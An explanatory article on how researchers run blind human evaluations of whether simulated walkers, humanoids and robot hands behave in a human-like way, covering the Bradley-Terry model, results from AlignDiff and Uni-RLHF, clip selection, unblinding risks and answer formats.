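# Blind human evaluation of how human-like an agent's behaviour is

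## What is a blind evaluation of human-likeness, and why use one?

A blind evaluation of human-likeness is a test in which people watch short videos of a simulated character or robot and judge how much its behaviour resembles a person's, without knowing how the researchers produced each video. Researchers who build game characters and robots use these tests because no agreed formula measures human-likeness. Some want to know whether a machine could pass for a person. Others have built a machine whose movement should become more or less human-like on request, and want to know whether it does.

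*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses a "walker", a robot with a torso and two legs that moves in a physics simulation. The program that controls the walker is an agent. At every time step, it receives the current state of the body and picks the next action using its policy, the rule it has learned for choosing what to do. The step-by-step record of one stretch of walking is a trajectory, and a video of it is a clip.

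An attribute is a describable quality of the behaviour. Yuan and colleagues defined five for the walker: speed, stride length, preference for one leg, torso height and human-likeness, which they call "humanness". The user requests a level for each, from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest). To test whether the requests for human-likeness worked, the researchers showed five evaluators three clips made at different requested levels of human-likeness and asked which looked most like a person and which looked least like one.

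### Why nobody has a formula

A walker's speed can be calculated without human evaluators because the simulator stores its position at every step. In *AlignDiff*, a closely related project, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took speed and torso height directly from the physics engine, but they write that human-likeness "can only be evaluated through human intuition".

*The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) points out that a child, an elderly beginner and a professional play the same game in very different ways, so "like a human" does not describe a single way of playing. Definitions in the literature also differ. One requires behaviour that nobody can distinguish from a human player's, while another requires only the feeling that a player is in control.

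Another reason is that much of what people know about movement is tacit. Most of us can recognise a natural walk but could not write down the equation for it. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) uses this case to argue that users will struggle to specify a motion style in symbols. The instructions that Yuan and colleagues gave their annotators, whose comparisons train the agent, show the difficulty. Their definition of humanness, the similarity between the agent's behaviour and humans, restates the word, and they add only a short list of faults to mark down, namely falling, shaking or unstable standing.

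Some researchers compute the distance between an agent's movements and recordings of real people. They have to choose the recordings and the distance measure, and they need human judges to check whether the result matches how human-like the movements look to people.

Success at a task doesn't show that an agent behaves like a human. Designers usually train such agents with reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that the designer's formula assigns to its behaviour. The agent's behaviour can vary freely in any respect the formula leaves out. Guan and colleagues give the example of a simulated humanoid whose reward combines moving speed with control force. It learns to run at the specified speed, but unnaturally.

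Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, studied agents that use a simulated hand to open a door. One agent succeeded in 96% of attempts by pressing the handle with the back of its hand while pulling, without properly holding it. An evaluator complained that it "opened the door rudely". Another agent succeeded in 43% of attempts, yet evaluators who saw it beside a human-operated hand almost never took it for the human. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, likewise report that agents can navigate a large video game map very well without looking human.

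Too much skill can reveal that an agent is a machine. Świechowski and Ślęzak write that judges strongly associate pixel-perfect aim in shooting games with bots, and they add that removing it often makes the bot too weak to be believable. Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off on four tasks for a simulated hand in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*. When they restricted an agent to movement patterns learned from human demonstrations, evaluators mistook it for a person more often, but its average success rate was 61%, compared with 68% for the unrestricted version.

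### How the walker learns to take requests

If nobody can write the reward down, it can be learned from people's judgements instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of this idea to two independent 2011 papers, which inferred an agent's objective from preferences between pairs of behaviours. Guan and colleagues later applied the idea to separate attributes, and Yuan and colleagues built on their work.

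Yuan and colleagues' process starts with comparisons by about 100 crowd workers, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. For the walker, an annotator watches two clips and says, separately for each attribute, which clip shows more of it or whether they are equal, so one clip can be rated faster but less human-like than the other. Annotators don't have to give numeric scores, which helps because it is hard to say what a human-likeness of 0.7 would look like.

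A neural network then turns the comparisons into scores. It reads a trajectory and outputs one strength score per attribute, and the link between scores and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If clips A and B have human-likeness scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the model puts the probability that an annotator calls A the more human-like at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

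Suppose A shows a steady walk and scores 1.2, while B shows a shuffle and scores 0.2. Then e^1.2 is about 3.32, e^0.2 is about 1.22, and the probability is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 2 would give 88%.

Training works backwards from people's known answers to the unknown scores. The network adjusts its scores to make those answers more probable. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. If the annotator picked B, the adjustment lowers A's score and raises B's. An "equal" answer counts as half a vote for each clip and draws the two scores together.

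The formula uses only the gap between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would predict the same 73%, so the scale has no natural zero and no connection to any real person. Yuan and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the range. If the scores ran from −3 to 2, clip A would land at 0.84 and clip B at 0.64. The highest-scoring clip therefore gets a level of 1 even if every clip in the collection shows a staggering robot.

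The remaining step is to train a policy that hits a requested level rather than one that scores as high as possible. Yuan and colleagues take pairs of recorded segments, add a request, and label the segment whose scores are closer to the request as preferred. If the request is 0.6 for human-likeness alone, clip B (0.04 away) is preferred to clip A (0.24 away), even though A looks more human. They use many of these automatic comparisons to train a reward model, a network that assigns a reward to each step given the request. They then train the policy with TD3BC, an algorithm that learns from stored recordings instead of fresh trials. The policy receives the requested levels and the state of the body as inputs.

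Dong and colleagues achieve the same goal with a different method. Their agent generates several candidate movement plans, scores each with the strength model, carries out the first step of the plan that comes closest to the request, and then plans again.

For speed and torso height, Yuan and colleagues could change the requested value every 200 steps and plot the walker's response. Human-likeness has no comparable measurement to plot. A researcher can run the strength model on the finished agent's trajectories, as Dong and colleagues did, but that model also guided the training, so its mistakes carry over into the evaluation. If the model treated an upright torso as the mark of a human walk, the agent would learn to hold its torso upright and would score well. People watching the clips can catch such an error, but only if they don't know which clip came from the highest request. Otherwise,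 they may judge the clips by that label and pay little attention to the walk.

### Following a request and passing for a person

Researchers use blind evaluations to support two quite different claims, and the word "human-like" makes them easy to confuse.

One claim is that the agent's behaviour shows more of the attribute when the user asks for more. Dong and colleagues tested this by requesting levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, shuffling the three clips and asking people to sort them. Such a test needs no footage of a human, since it compares the agent only with itself. The five-evaluator study of the walker is also of this kind, so Yuan and colleagues conclude from it that the agent follows the humanness setting, not that anyone would take it for a person.

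The other claim is that the agent passes for a person, and testing that claim requires a human for comparison. Guo and colleagues showed evaluators a clip of the agent beside a clip of a human demonstrator and asked them to choose which was the human, with no option to abstain. They distinguished this from a ranking test, in which both clips may come from agents and evaluators pick the more human-like one. An agent can rank first in such a test without passing for a person if the other agents are even less human-like.

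Neither claim implies the other. A walker might collapse when the requested human-likeness is 0.1, lurch at 0.5 and march stiffly at 0.9. Evaluators would easily sort its clips by requested level but would never mistake one for a person's walk. Another might walk convincingly at every level. Evaluators would always take it for a person, even though the control for human-likeness had no effect.

### From the imitation game to recorded clips

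Testing whether a machine can pass for a person is a much older idea. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question of whether machines can think. Instead of defining "machine" and "think", it replaces the question with a game in which an interrogator questions a computer and a human by keyboard and tries to work out which is which. Blind evaluation similarly relies on a judge who cannot see the source when a definition is out of reach.

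Game researchers adapted Turing's test to judge behaviour instead of conversation. In 2008 Philip Hingston proposed the BotPrize, a contest for programs that play the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004*. *Botprize 2010*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, describes the first two contests as close to Turing's design, with a bot, a judge and a human confederate in each match. From 2010 every human was both player and judge. Each had a gun with two modes of fire that looked identical, one for opponents they believed to be bots and one for those they believed to be human.

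Two bots won in 2012 with humanness ratings of 52% each, while the human players averaged 40%, according to UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012). Bots rated more human than the human players have probably matched the judges' idea of a person, which may not be how people actually play.

One of the winners, MirrorBot, mirrored behaviour, and the paper *MirrorBot* argues that this helped it seem human. Mirroring depends on a live encounter, and so do the judge's best ways to detect a bot. Turing's interrogator can follow up an evasive answer with a harder question, and a BotPrize judge can chase an opponent to see how it reacts. An evaluator watching a clip can't do either, so if the walker never meets an obstacle in the recording, the evaluator can't see how it would have handled one.

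However, a recording lets every evaluator see exactly the same behaviour, as often as necessary and side by side with an alternative, and researchers can hide where it came from. Evaluators watching a clip of the walker also judge posture, rhythm and balance instead of words, which were all they had to judge in Turing's test because the keyboard hid the body. The камera view can also affect accuracy. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite a study in which people judged game bots more accurately from a third-person view than from the bot's first-person view.

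## What did evaluators find when agents were asked to be more or less human-like?

In the two studies closest to this question, people mostly ordered the clips by how human-like the agents had been asked to be. Yuan and colleagues showed one set of three clips to five people, while Dong and colleagues collected 2,160 questionnaires from 424 people. Dong and Yuan worked on both studies, so the larger one is not an independent check on the smaller.

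### Five evaluators and three clips

Yuan and colleagues trained their walker on 4,000 comparisons covering its five attributes. Each clip lasted 200 time steps, or four seconds at 50 frames per second. The annotators, all paid and aged between 18 and 45, first saw five worked examples. To catch careless work, the researchers mixed in some pairs that experts had already labelled, and they discarded labels that fell below a set accuracy. These measures raised agreement with the experts to 98% on a driving task, a left turn at a junction, but it is much easier to say which clip is better for that task than for a human-like walk.

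Dong and colleagues had three of their annotators label the same 100 pairs of clips of the walker. All three gave the same answer about human-likeness for 72% of the pairs, the lowest figure for any of the five attributes, and about speed for 84%. Leaving out the "equal" answers raises agreement to 86% for human-likeness and 99% for speed. People do share an idea of what a human-like walk is, but they agree on it less than they agree on what a fast walk is.

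In the TD3BC training, Yuan and colleagues fed the requested levels to both the policy and a value network, which estimates how much reward will follow an action. Training favours actions with a high estimated value, which bring the walk closer to the request, and penalises actions that differ from those in the recordings. The penalty stops the walker from trying movements whose results the value network can't estimate reliably. It also limits how human-like the walk can become, since a request for 1 will usually produce a walk close to the most human-like recordings.

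For the blind evaluation, the researchers recorded one trajectory at each of three requested levels of human-likeness (0.1, 0.6 and 1). All five evaluators picked the level-1 clip as the most human-like. Four picked the level-0.1 clip as the least human-like, so their rankings matched the requested order. Assuming that nobody named the same clip as both most and least human-like, the fifth picked the level-0.6 clip as the least human-like, swapping the lower two.

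Yuan and colleagues conclude that their agents "follow the abstraction metrics well", meaning attributes such as human-likeness that only people can judge. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that viewers could see a difference between these three clips in the requested direction, more clearly at the top of the scale than at the bottom. The five matching answers are unlikely to be lucky guesses, but all five people judged the same three clips, and another recording at the same levels might have looked different.

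The strength of this result also depends on details the researchers leave out. They do not report how they chose the three trajectories. If they took the first one recorded at each level, the clips are a fair but tiny sample, whereas if they picked the clearest of, say, twenty, the evaluators mainly confirmed the researchers' own judgment. They also do not report the levels they requested for the other four attributes, so a reader cannot tell whether the level-1 clip also showed a faster or more upright walker.

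Yuan and colleagues don't identify the evaluators, who may have been strangers to the project or laboratory colleagues who had watched the walker for months. They also don't say how the question was worded, how long the clips were, in what order people saw them, or whether anyone could answer "can't tell". The evaluators saw no clips from a differently trained agent, so it is unclear whether a cruder method would have done just as well.

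### 2,160 questionnaires about three robots

Dong and colleagues compared AlignDiff, their planning agent, with three other ways of building an agent that takes requests. All four used the same strength model to score behaviour. The robots were the walker, a one-legged hopper, and a three-dimensional simulated humanoid, which is much harder to keep upright. Only the walker and the humanoid had human-likeness as an attribute.

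Evaluators read a description of the robot and the attribute. For the walker, they also watched three seconds of its earlier movement and learned the attribute's level at that point. They then watched three five-second clips, shuffled, with the attribute at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They had to label the clips 0, 1 and 2, using each number only once, but could mark one or more clips "None" if they found them too hard to place.

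The researchers collected 270 sets of clips for each algorithm. They trained each of the four algorithms once on human labels and once on labels that a script computed from the simulator. Since 270 × 4 × 2 is 2,160, exactly the number of questionnaires, one person probably judged each set, and each person probably judged about five. However, Dong and colleagues also describe a questionnaire as containing several ranking questions, which is hard to reconcile with this interpretation. If it is right, the design is nearly the reverse of the five-evaluator study, in which several people judged one set. Spreading the evaluators over many recordings makes it much harder for one lucky or well-chosen clip to decide the result.

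For human-likeness, evaluators sorted the following shares of the sets correctly:

| Agent | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| AlignDiff | 93.33% | 72.88% |
| Agent based on TD3BC | 64.00% | 0.00% |
| Sequence model, which predicts the next action from the request and the recent past | 1.02% | 27.66% |
| Imitation agent, which copies recorded actions that fit the request | 2.88% | 21.82% |

The TD3BC row is the most relevant to the five-evaluator study because that agent is closely related to the walker that Yuan and colleagues tested. Evaluators ordered its clips correctly 64% of the time, compared with four of Yuan and colleagues' five evaluators (80%). With only five people, the two figures are compatible. But 64% means that evaluators misordered about one set in three, which is hard to guess from the five-evaluator result alone, where everyone found the most human-like clip and one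 person missed the least human-like one.

AlignDiff did far better, and the example clips that Dong and colleagues describe suggest why. At 0.9, the walker runs much as a person does. At 0.5 it relies on one leg, like someone with an injury, and at 0.1 it barely moves its legs and takes tiny, broken steps. The humanoid walks on both legs at 0.9, moves on one leg at 0.5, and collapses in convulsions at 0.1. Those three humanoid clips are easy to sort without judging gait closely. Yet evaluators failed on more than a quarter of AlignDiff's humanoid sets, so many of the clips must have been less clear-cut than the examples.

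The sorting test can't support Dong and colleagues' claim that AlignDiff can "exhibit the most human-like behavior", because evaluators compared AlignDiff's clips only with one another, not with clips from rival methods.

The lowest scores in the table, 0% and 1%, are well below the one in six that someone would get by ordering three clips at random. The most likely cause is the "None" option. Dong and colleagues write that the other agents failed to learn useful policies for the humanoid, and if a robot falls over at every level, evaluators have no basis for ordering the clips. If the researchers counted "None" as a wrong answer, the score doesn't distinguish an agent whose control does nothing from one whose control works backwards. They don't report how often people chose "None" or how they scored it. They also don't give the number of questionnaires behind each percentage, so readers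 can't calculate a margin of error for the 93%.

In the published table, the three rival agents' humanoid figures for human-likeness (21.82%, 27.66% and 0.00%) are identical to those in the row above, which gives the general results for agents trained on human labels. Only AlignDiff's figure changes, from 66.10% to 72.88%. The researchers don't explain the repetition, but judging by the printed averages, the mistake is probably in the general row and the human-likeness figures are probably right. For human-likeness, the imitation agent's 2.88 and 21.82 average 12.35, as printed, and the sequence model's figures also match their printed average. In the general row, the same humanoid figures would give these two agents averages of 8.88 and 21.00, but the table has 7.06 and 23.12. The TD3BC-based agent's 0.00% fits the printed averages in both rows, so we can't tell from them whether it belongs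 in both.

### Equal accuracy across groups

Dong and colleagues tried to show that their questionnaire was reliable by comparing groups of evaluators. They used a t-test, which compares the gap between two groups' averages with the variation within the groups. They found no detectable difference in accuracy between men and women (t = 0.22, p = 0.82) or between people with and without experience of AI (t = 0.14, p = 0.89). A p-value of 0.82 means that, if the two groups were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 82% of the time. The researchers conclude from these results that the questionnaire is unbiased and the results are reliable.

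The t-tests rule out the possibility that the accuracy figures depend heavily on having recruited, say, mostly AI enthusiasts. They don't show whether evaluators were judging human-likeness at all, which matters more. If every evaluator had simply marked the robot that fell over as the least human-like and the fastest one as the most, men and women would still have been equally accurate, as would novices and experts, and the t-tests would have come out the same.

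The statistics also do not fully support the conclusion. A high p-value means only that the researchers failed to find a difference; to establish that there is none, they would need to show that any plausible gap is small. The tests also compare average accuracy across the whole questionnaire, much of which concerned speed, height and stride. People could largely agree about those and still disagree about human-likeness, the attribute on which the annotators agreed least.

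### Requested levels in studies from 2026

Later researchers have run similar tests on animation. A motion generator outputs a finished sequence of body poses and, unlike the walker, does not have to keep a simulated body from falling over. It therefore makes different kinds of errors, but the evaluator's job is much the same.

Liao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Style Slider*, built a generator that adds a style such as anger to a neutral movement. A level of 0 leaves the movement neutral, 1 matches a reference performance, and higher levels exaggerate it. Eleven university participants watched shuffled sets of three clips, made at levels 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, for six movements. They rated each clip from 1 to 7 for strength of style and, separately, for naturalness, and did the same for clips from an older generator.

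On average, the new generator's style ratings rose with the requested level, from 3.92 to 4.61 to 5.18, while the older generator's stayed flat at about 3.5. Naturalness hardly changed, staying between 4.5 and 4.9. The results were less consistent for individual movements. Participants' mean ratings came out in the right order for only three of the six movements with the new generator, and for none with the older one. A sign test on that difference gives p = 0.25, the same as the chance that three coin tosses all land on the same side. If Liao and colleagues had tested a single movement, as Yuan and colleagues tested a single set of clips, they could have reported either a perfect order or a failure, depending on the movement.

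Another generator takes a requested level of physical effort as input. To evaluate it, Siy, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EMA*, made clips of 14 actions at seven levels of effort, from 0.7 to 1.3 times normal, with three random seeds for each combination. Each of 21 participants rated all 294 clips on two sliding scales, one from low to high effort and the other from "Artificially Generated" to "Completely Human-like".

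The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Requested and perceived effort correlated at 0.41, so the control worked, though many other things also affected the ratings. Requested effort and perceived human-likeness had a weak positive correlation of 0.16, mainly because the slowest clips looked artificial. Siy and colleagues had expected more effort to make the movement look less human. A request for one attribute can therefore change how people perceive another, which is a reason to record the walker's other four settings.

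The fullest test of whether people see the requested level used still images. In *ScoreDial* (2026), 15 raters scored pictures of soap for how translucent it looked and pictures of tyres for how slip-resistant they looked. For each attribute, the researchers made 40 images, eight at each of five requested levels, and the raters did not know which level had been requested for each image. The raters' average scores correlated with the requested level at 0.86 for soap and 0.83 for tyres. These correlations are much higher than the 0.41 for effort, but this may be partly because averaging cancels out much of the disagreement between people, whereas Siy and colleagues appear to have used individual ratings.

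The design of *ScoreDial* would carry over easily to a walker. Using eight examples per level, rather than one clip, shows how much the result varies when the request stays the same. Each rater also saw eight images a second time without being told. The researchers had decided beforehand to exclude anyone whose two scores for the same image differed by more than two points on average, but no one exceeded that limit. Hidden repeats test whether each person judges consistently, which checks the evaluators more directly than comparing men with women. Neither check would reveal that raters were all using the same wrong criterion, since people can apply a wrong criterion consistently.

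Unlike an image or an animation, a real robot may fall if its walk is made more expressive. *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026) tested a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, at five levels of style intensity. Higher levels were meant to strengthen human-like cues such as a slower rhythm and a swaying upper body. The robot completed 120 of 125 trials (96%), which is good evidence that it can carry out the styles safely but doesn't show whether a bystander could tell the five levels apart.

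### Requests in words

Some recent evaluations replace the numerical level with a description and ask people whether the behaviour fits it. In *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* (2026), the request specifies how simulated pedestrians should react to a robot. Participants watch three videos and label the pedestrians in each as giving way to the robot, getting in its way or ignoring it. A label counts as correct if it matches the request. This test is harder for the agent to pass than one where people sort clips by human-likeness, because people who sort already know which quality varies and only have to find the direction, while here they have to identify the behaviour itself.

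In *ROOT* (2026), raters read a description of a gait, such as a canter for a four-legged robot, and choose which of two anonymous videos matches it better, or answer that there is no clear distinction. The researchers score their method by dividing its wins by its wins plus losses, which leaves out the undecided answers. With 12 wins, 8 losses and 80 undecided answers, the method would score 60%, the same as with 60 wins and 40 losses. The undecided answers are arguably the main finding in the first case, so the score means little without them. If Dong and colleagues did count "None" answers as wrong instead of leaving them out, their scoring is harsher on an agent whose clips all look alike.

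The evaluation in *LYRIC* (2026) comes closest to the side-by-side comparison of methods that the AlignDiff study lacked. It tested a simulated character that handles objects according to written instructions and, like the walker, has a body that must obey physics. Fourteen participants completed 266 trials. In each, they saw four anonymous candidates in random order and chose the one that best followed the instruction and the one that looked most natural. They could also answer that none was acceptable. Because participants compared the methods directly, a win on naturalness supports the claim that one method's movement looks more natural than the others'. Dong and colleagues would have needed to have the same evaluator compare clips from all four agents at 0.9 before calling AlignDiff's behaviour the most human-like.

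## How is a blind evaluation set up, and what can unblind it?

To run a blind evaluation, a researcher chooses trajectories, turns them into clips, replaces the condition labels with codes, collects evaluators' answers, and only then looks up which condition each clip came from. Removing the labels is easy, but evaluators can often work out the condition from something else, such as the clip's length. The researcher can also bias the result by choosing which clips to show.

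### Choosing the trajectories

An agent can produce thousands of trajectories, but evaluators will watch only a handful. A random sample shows how the agent usually behaves, while a selection of the best trajectories shows what it can do at its best.

For each agent and each of the four simulated-hand tasks, Luqman and colleagues rendered 25 trajectories, ranked them by a score that combined task success with human-likeness, and kept the top five. Each clip an evaluator saw was drawn at random from those five. They don't give the formula for the score, but the human-likeness part probably comes from their measures of distance between the agent's movements and recorded human ones.

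This makes a large difference when an agent often fails. Their most convincing agent moves a ball to a target in only 23% of attempts, or about six in 25. If the score ranks every success above every failure, a batch with six successes would fill all five places with successes, and evaluators would see no failures. Some batches would contain fewer than five successes, but about 90% of the clips shown to evaluators would still be successes.

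Across the four tasks, evaluators mistook this agent for a person in 43% of trials. If the 20 trajectories per task that they didn't see would have fooled people just as often, the average rate across all trajectories is also 43%. If those would have fooled nobody, the average is a fifth of that, or about 9%. Assuming that lower-scoring trajectories are no more convincing than higher-scoring ones, the average is somewhere between 9% and 43%, and the published result doesn't narrow that range.

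Luqman and colleagues applied the rule to every agent "so that no agent is favored at selection time". This stops the researchers from hand-picking good clips for their own method, but it can still favor erratic agents, whose averages rise more when their bad attempts are dropped. Suppose people would give agent A's trajectories an average of 60 points out of 100, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5, and agent B's an average of 55, with a standard deviation of 15. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best five of 25 average about 1.34 standard deviations above the mean, which puts B ahead by 75 to 67. If the researchers' score has a correlation of only 0.5 with people's judgments, the gains halve, and B still leads by 65 to 63.

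If an agent never completes the task, its failures can unblind the evaluation. Luqman and colleagues report that failing the task immediately revealed some agents as non-human. In the hammer task, one of the agents from the 2025 study by Guo and colleagues never drove in the nail, while Luqman and colleagues' version of that agent succeeded in 87% of attempts. Evaluators could have told the two apart by whether the nail was driven in.

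The paper describes how clips were selected for the agents but not for the humans. The human demonstrations were all successful, but one evaluator judged a human clip to be a machine's because the hand, which a person was operating remotely, overshot the target twice as a result. If the human clips were an ordinary sample, the evaluation compared the agents' best attempts with people's average ones.

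Luqman and colleagues write that their survey closely follows the 2025 one, which suggests that Guo and colleagues may have used the same rule. However, Guo and colleagues don't say how they chose the clips in either their paper or their project page, though both explain the questions, order and scoring. The evaluators' comments don't show how the clips were chosen either. Some complained that a hand couldn't lift the hammer or threw it, but several agents almost never succeeded at that task, so even their best five attempts would have been failures.

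Comparing agents from different studies can also mislead if the clips and the scores come from different runs. Luqman and colleagues reran seven older agents and got slightly worse scores than the published ones. They report the published scores, but the clips presumably came from their reruns, so the agents that evaluators watched may have been weaker than the reported scores suggest.

To support a claim about typical behaviour, researchers should choose clips at random and report how many trajectories they chose from. They can use best-case clips to support a claim about best-case behaviour, provided that they select the human clips in the same way.

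### Rendering the clips

Clip length can reveal which clip shows the human, and it is the easiest clue to overlook. In Guo and colleagues' hammer task, the human demonstrators took 451 steps on average, while the simulator stopped the agents after 200. If the clips were played in full at the same speed, the human one would last more than twice as long, and an evaluator who noticed could identify the human from length alone. Guo and colleagues don't say whether they trimmed the clips.

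A human clip cut to 200 steps would often end before the nail is in, and speeding the clip up would change the rhythm that evaluators are supposed to judge. It is better to give the agent as much time as the person had. When Guo and colleagues raised the limit to 450 steps in a separate experiment, their agent's success rate rose from 56% to 72%.

For the walker, the equivalent problem is falling. If the simulator stops recording at a fall, a two-second clip among four-second ones must contain a fall. The researcher can fix this by recording every clip for the full four seconds. The fall should stay in, because it is part of how the agent behaves, and removing it would change the claim to "the agent looks human when it stays upright". But one fall can decide a comparison, so it helps to report how many clips at each level contain one, and to repeat the analysis on the sets in which nobody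 falls.

The rendering should be the same in every condition. A simulator can replay stored body positions, so one script can render all the clips with the same camera, floor, lighting, resolution and frame rate. The same walk looks jerkier at 15 frames per second than at 50, and evaluators may mistake the jerkiness for a fault in the gait. A camera that follows the walker makes speed hard to judge, while a fixed camera lets a fast walker leave the frame. Either can work if every clip uses the same one.

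An easy way to check for leaks is to show a few people each clip's file name, length and opening frame, but not the movement. If they can sort the clips by condition from those, the evaluators could too.

### Codes, order and the person in the room

A file name like "humanness_0.1_seed3.mp4" unblinds the evaluation because it reveals the requested level of humanness. Labelling clips 1, 2 and 3 in order of that level does the same. Random codes solve both problems, and using different codes for each evaluator prevents evaluators who talk to one another from matching clips by code.

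Position matters because people who see no difference between two clips may still favour one side. Suppose they choose the clip on the left 60% of the time. If the high-level clip is always on the left, it will win 60% of comparisons even when the clips are indistinguishable. Swapping the sides in half the trials brings this down to 50%. Three clips have six possible orders, so a team can use each order equally often if it has six evaluators, or if the number of sets is a multiple of six. The order of the questions should vary too, since people get tired and their standards drift. Guo and colleagues randomised it for each evaluator.

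The person who trained the agent will usually recognise its clips, but someone who doesn't recognise them can run the session. A person who knows which clips are the agent's may give judges hints, such as leaning forward at the right clip or asking "are you sure?" after a wrong answer. Medical trials can similarly have results judged by an assessor who doesn't know which treatment each patient received, but they often don't. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) reviewed 258 trials from four leading journals. In 152 of them, at least some patients or staff knew who was getting which treatment, and few of those trials used a separate assessor who didn't know.

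Feedback between trials can also unblind an evaluator. An evaluator told after each answer whether it was right will soon discover any difference between the conditions, even just a shadow on the floor. Repeating clips causes a milder problem. Guo and colleagues ran their find-the-human test before their ranking test. If a clip appeared in both, an evaluator who had already decided it was human had a reason to choose it again.

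Researchers should explain how they blinded people as well as stating that they did. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* covers 52 trials, 18 of which relied on ratings by an assessor. In all 18, the researchers reported that the assessors were blind, but in five they didn't explain how they kept the assessors blind.

### Wording the question and choosing an answer format

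The question should match the claim. "Which clip shows the human?" suits a claim that an agent passes as a person, and "Which clip looks more human-like?" suits a comparison between agents' clips. "Which looks best?" suits neither, since people may prefer a graceful walk that no person has. Guo and colleagues told evaluators that at least one of the two clips came from a human, so an evaluator could believe that both did and have no sensible answer.

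The question also shouldn't include the criteria used in training. Evaluators given the walker annotators' list of faults would be checking whether the agent had learned the list, and might not notice when a steady walk looks nothing like a person's.

The answer format determines what the researcher can learn:

| Format | What it measures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two clips | Which clip looks more human | The size of the difference, and whether either clip looks human |
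| Best and worst of three | The order of the three clips | The gaps between them, and whether any looks human |
| Full ranking | The order of all the clips | The gaps, and reliability in the middle of a long list |
| Numerical rating | How human each clip looks, and the gaps | Comparability, since people use scales differently |
| Choice with "equal" or "None" | Whether people see a difference worth reporting | Faint impressions that a forced choice would have picked up |

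Choosing between two clips is the easiest task for the evaluator, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from three with three clips to 28 with eight. Guo and colleagues used a small tournament to limit the number to at most 17, and ranked each clip by the share of its matches it won. That share ignores the strength of the opponents. A clip that loses its only match to the eventual winner scores 0%, while a worse clip that beats one very weak opponent and then loses scores 50%. The Bradley-Terry model described earlier avoids this problem because it estimates all the clips' scores together.

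Pairwise comparisons can also reveal inconsistent judging. If a judge prefers clip A to B, B to C, and C to A, they probably find the three much alike or are switching between criteria. A ranking can't show this because it requires a single consistent order. For three clips, asking for the best and the worst gives the same information as a full ranking. With four or more, it leaves the order of the middle clips unknown.

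None of these comparisons can show whether the winner looks human, but a rating can. If one evaluator rates three clips 2, 3 and 4 out of 7 and another rates them 5, 6 and 7, they agree about the order and the gaps but disagree about whether the walker resembles a person. The disagreement may be real, or the second evaluator may just be more generous. Researchers can remove the effect of generosity by comparing each rating only with that evaluator's other ratings, but then they lose the absolute level they wanted to measure.

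A forced choice doesn't show whether people had a preference. If ten people split five to five, they may all be guessing, or there may be two groups with firm and opposite ideas of what a human walk looks like. A confidence question separates the two cases. Guo and colleagues included one with a five-point scale, but used it in their main analysis only to break ties. An "equal" button is a simpler way to record indifference, though cautious people will press it more often than others. A "none" option needs a precise definition, because "these all look terrible" and "I can't tell these apart" are different findings.

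For the walker, it is sensible to have raters pick the best and worst of three clips, with a "can't tell" option, and then rate each clip. The ratings come second so that they don't influence the choice.

### Unmasking the results

Before opening the key that decodes the evaluators' answers, the researchers should decide how to score "can't tell", when to exclude a careless evaluator, and which result is the main one. Otherwise the answers can influence those decisions.

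In the five-evaluator study, a researcher who chose the main measure after seeing the answers could report 100% (for the most human-like clip) or 80% (for the least). A researcher who decided that the fifth evaluator hadn't been paying attention could report 100% on both. Yuan and colleagues reported both counts, so there is no sign that they made either choice, but a plan written beforehand would have ruled both out.

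Some teams will want to ask the evaluators at the end whether they guessed the conditions, and how. If the agent follows the request well, evaluators should be able to guess which clip had the highest level just by watching the walk, so a correct guess doesn't by itself mean the blinding failed. A reason such as "it swung its legs properly" refers to the effect under study. The blinding failed if the reason is something like "it was the long one", because the clip's length then gave away the condition.

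### Watching recordings or interacting live

Everything so far assumes that evaluators watch recordings. They could instead interact with the agent, perhaps by pushing the walker.

Researchers compared recorded and live evaluation in a simulated playroom, where an agent had to follow written instructions such as putting a toy robot on a bed. For the recorded version, they replayed a person's earlier instructions and movements and let the agent respond. Raters watched the result, could skip back and forth, and marked whether the agent had succeeded. For the live version, a person gave the instructions and could react to what the agent did. The best agent succeeded in 57% of the recorded episodes and 59% of the live ones, and the agents ranked in the same order in both.

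That result is encouraging for anyone who can only use recordings, but it has limits. The researchers left out requests to hand over an object or do two things in a row from the recorded version, because a replayed partner can't respond to the agent. So the two methods agreed on tasks where the partner's reactions mattered least. The raters were also judging success, which is easier to define than human-likeness. Even in the live version, other people judged the agents afterwards from recordings. The comparison therefore shows that live interaction hardly changed how the agents performed, but not whether someone who has interacted with an agent judges it differently from someone who has watched it.

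Live testing also makes blinding harder, because an evaluator who moves the walker's human-likeness slider knows whether the setting went up or down. The researcher could hide the slider's numbers and reverse its direction for half the evaluators, or let evaluators disturb the walker while the software sets the human-likeness level.

### How much difference does blinding make?

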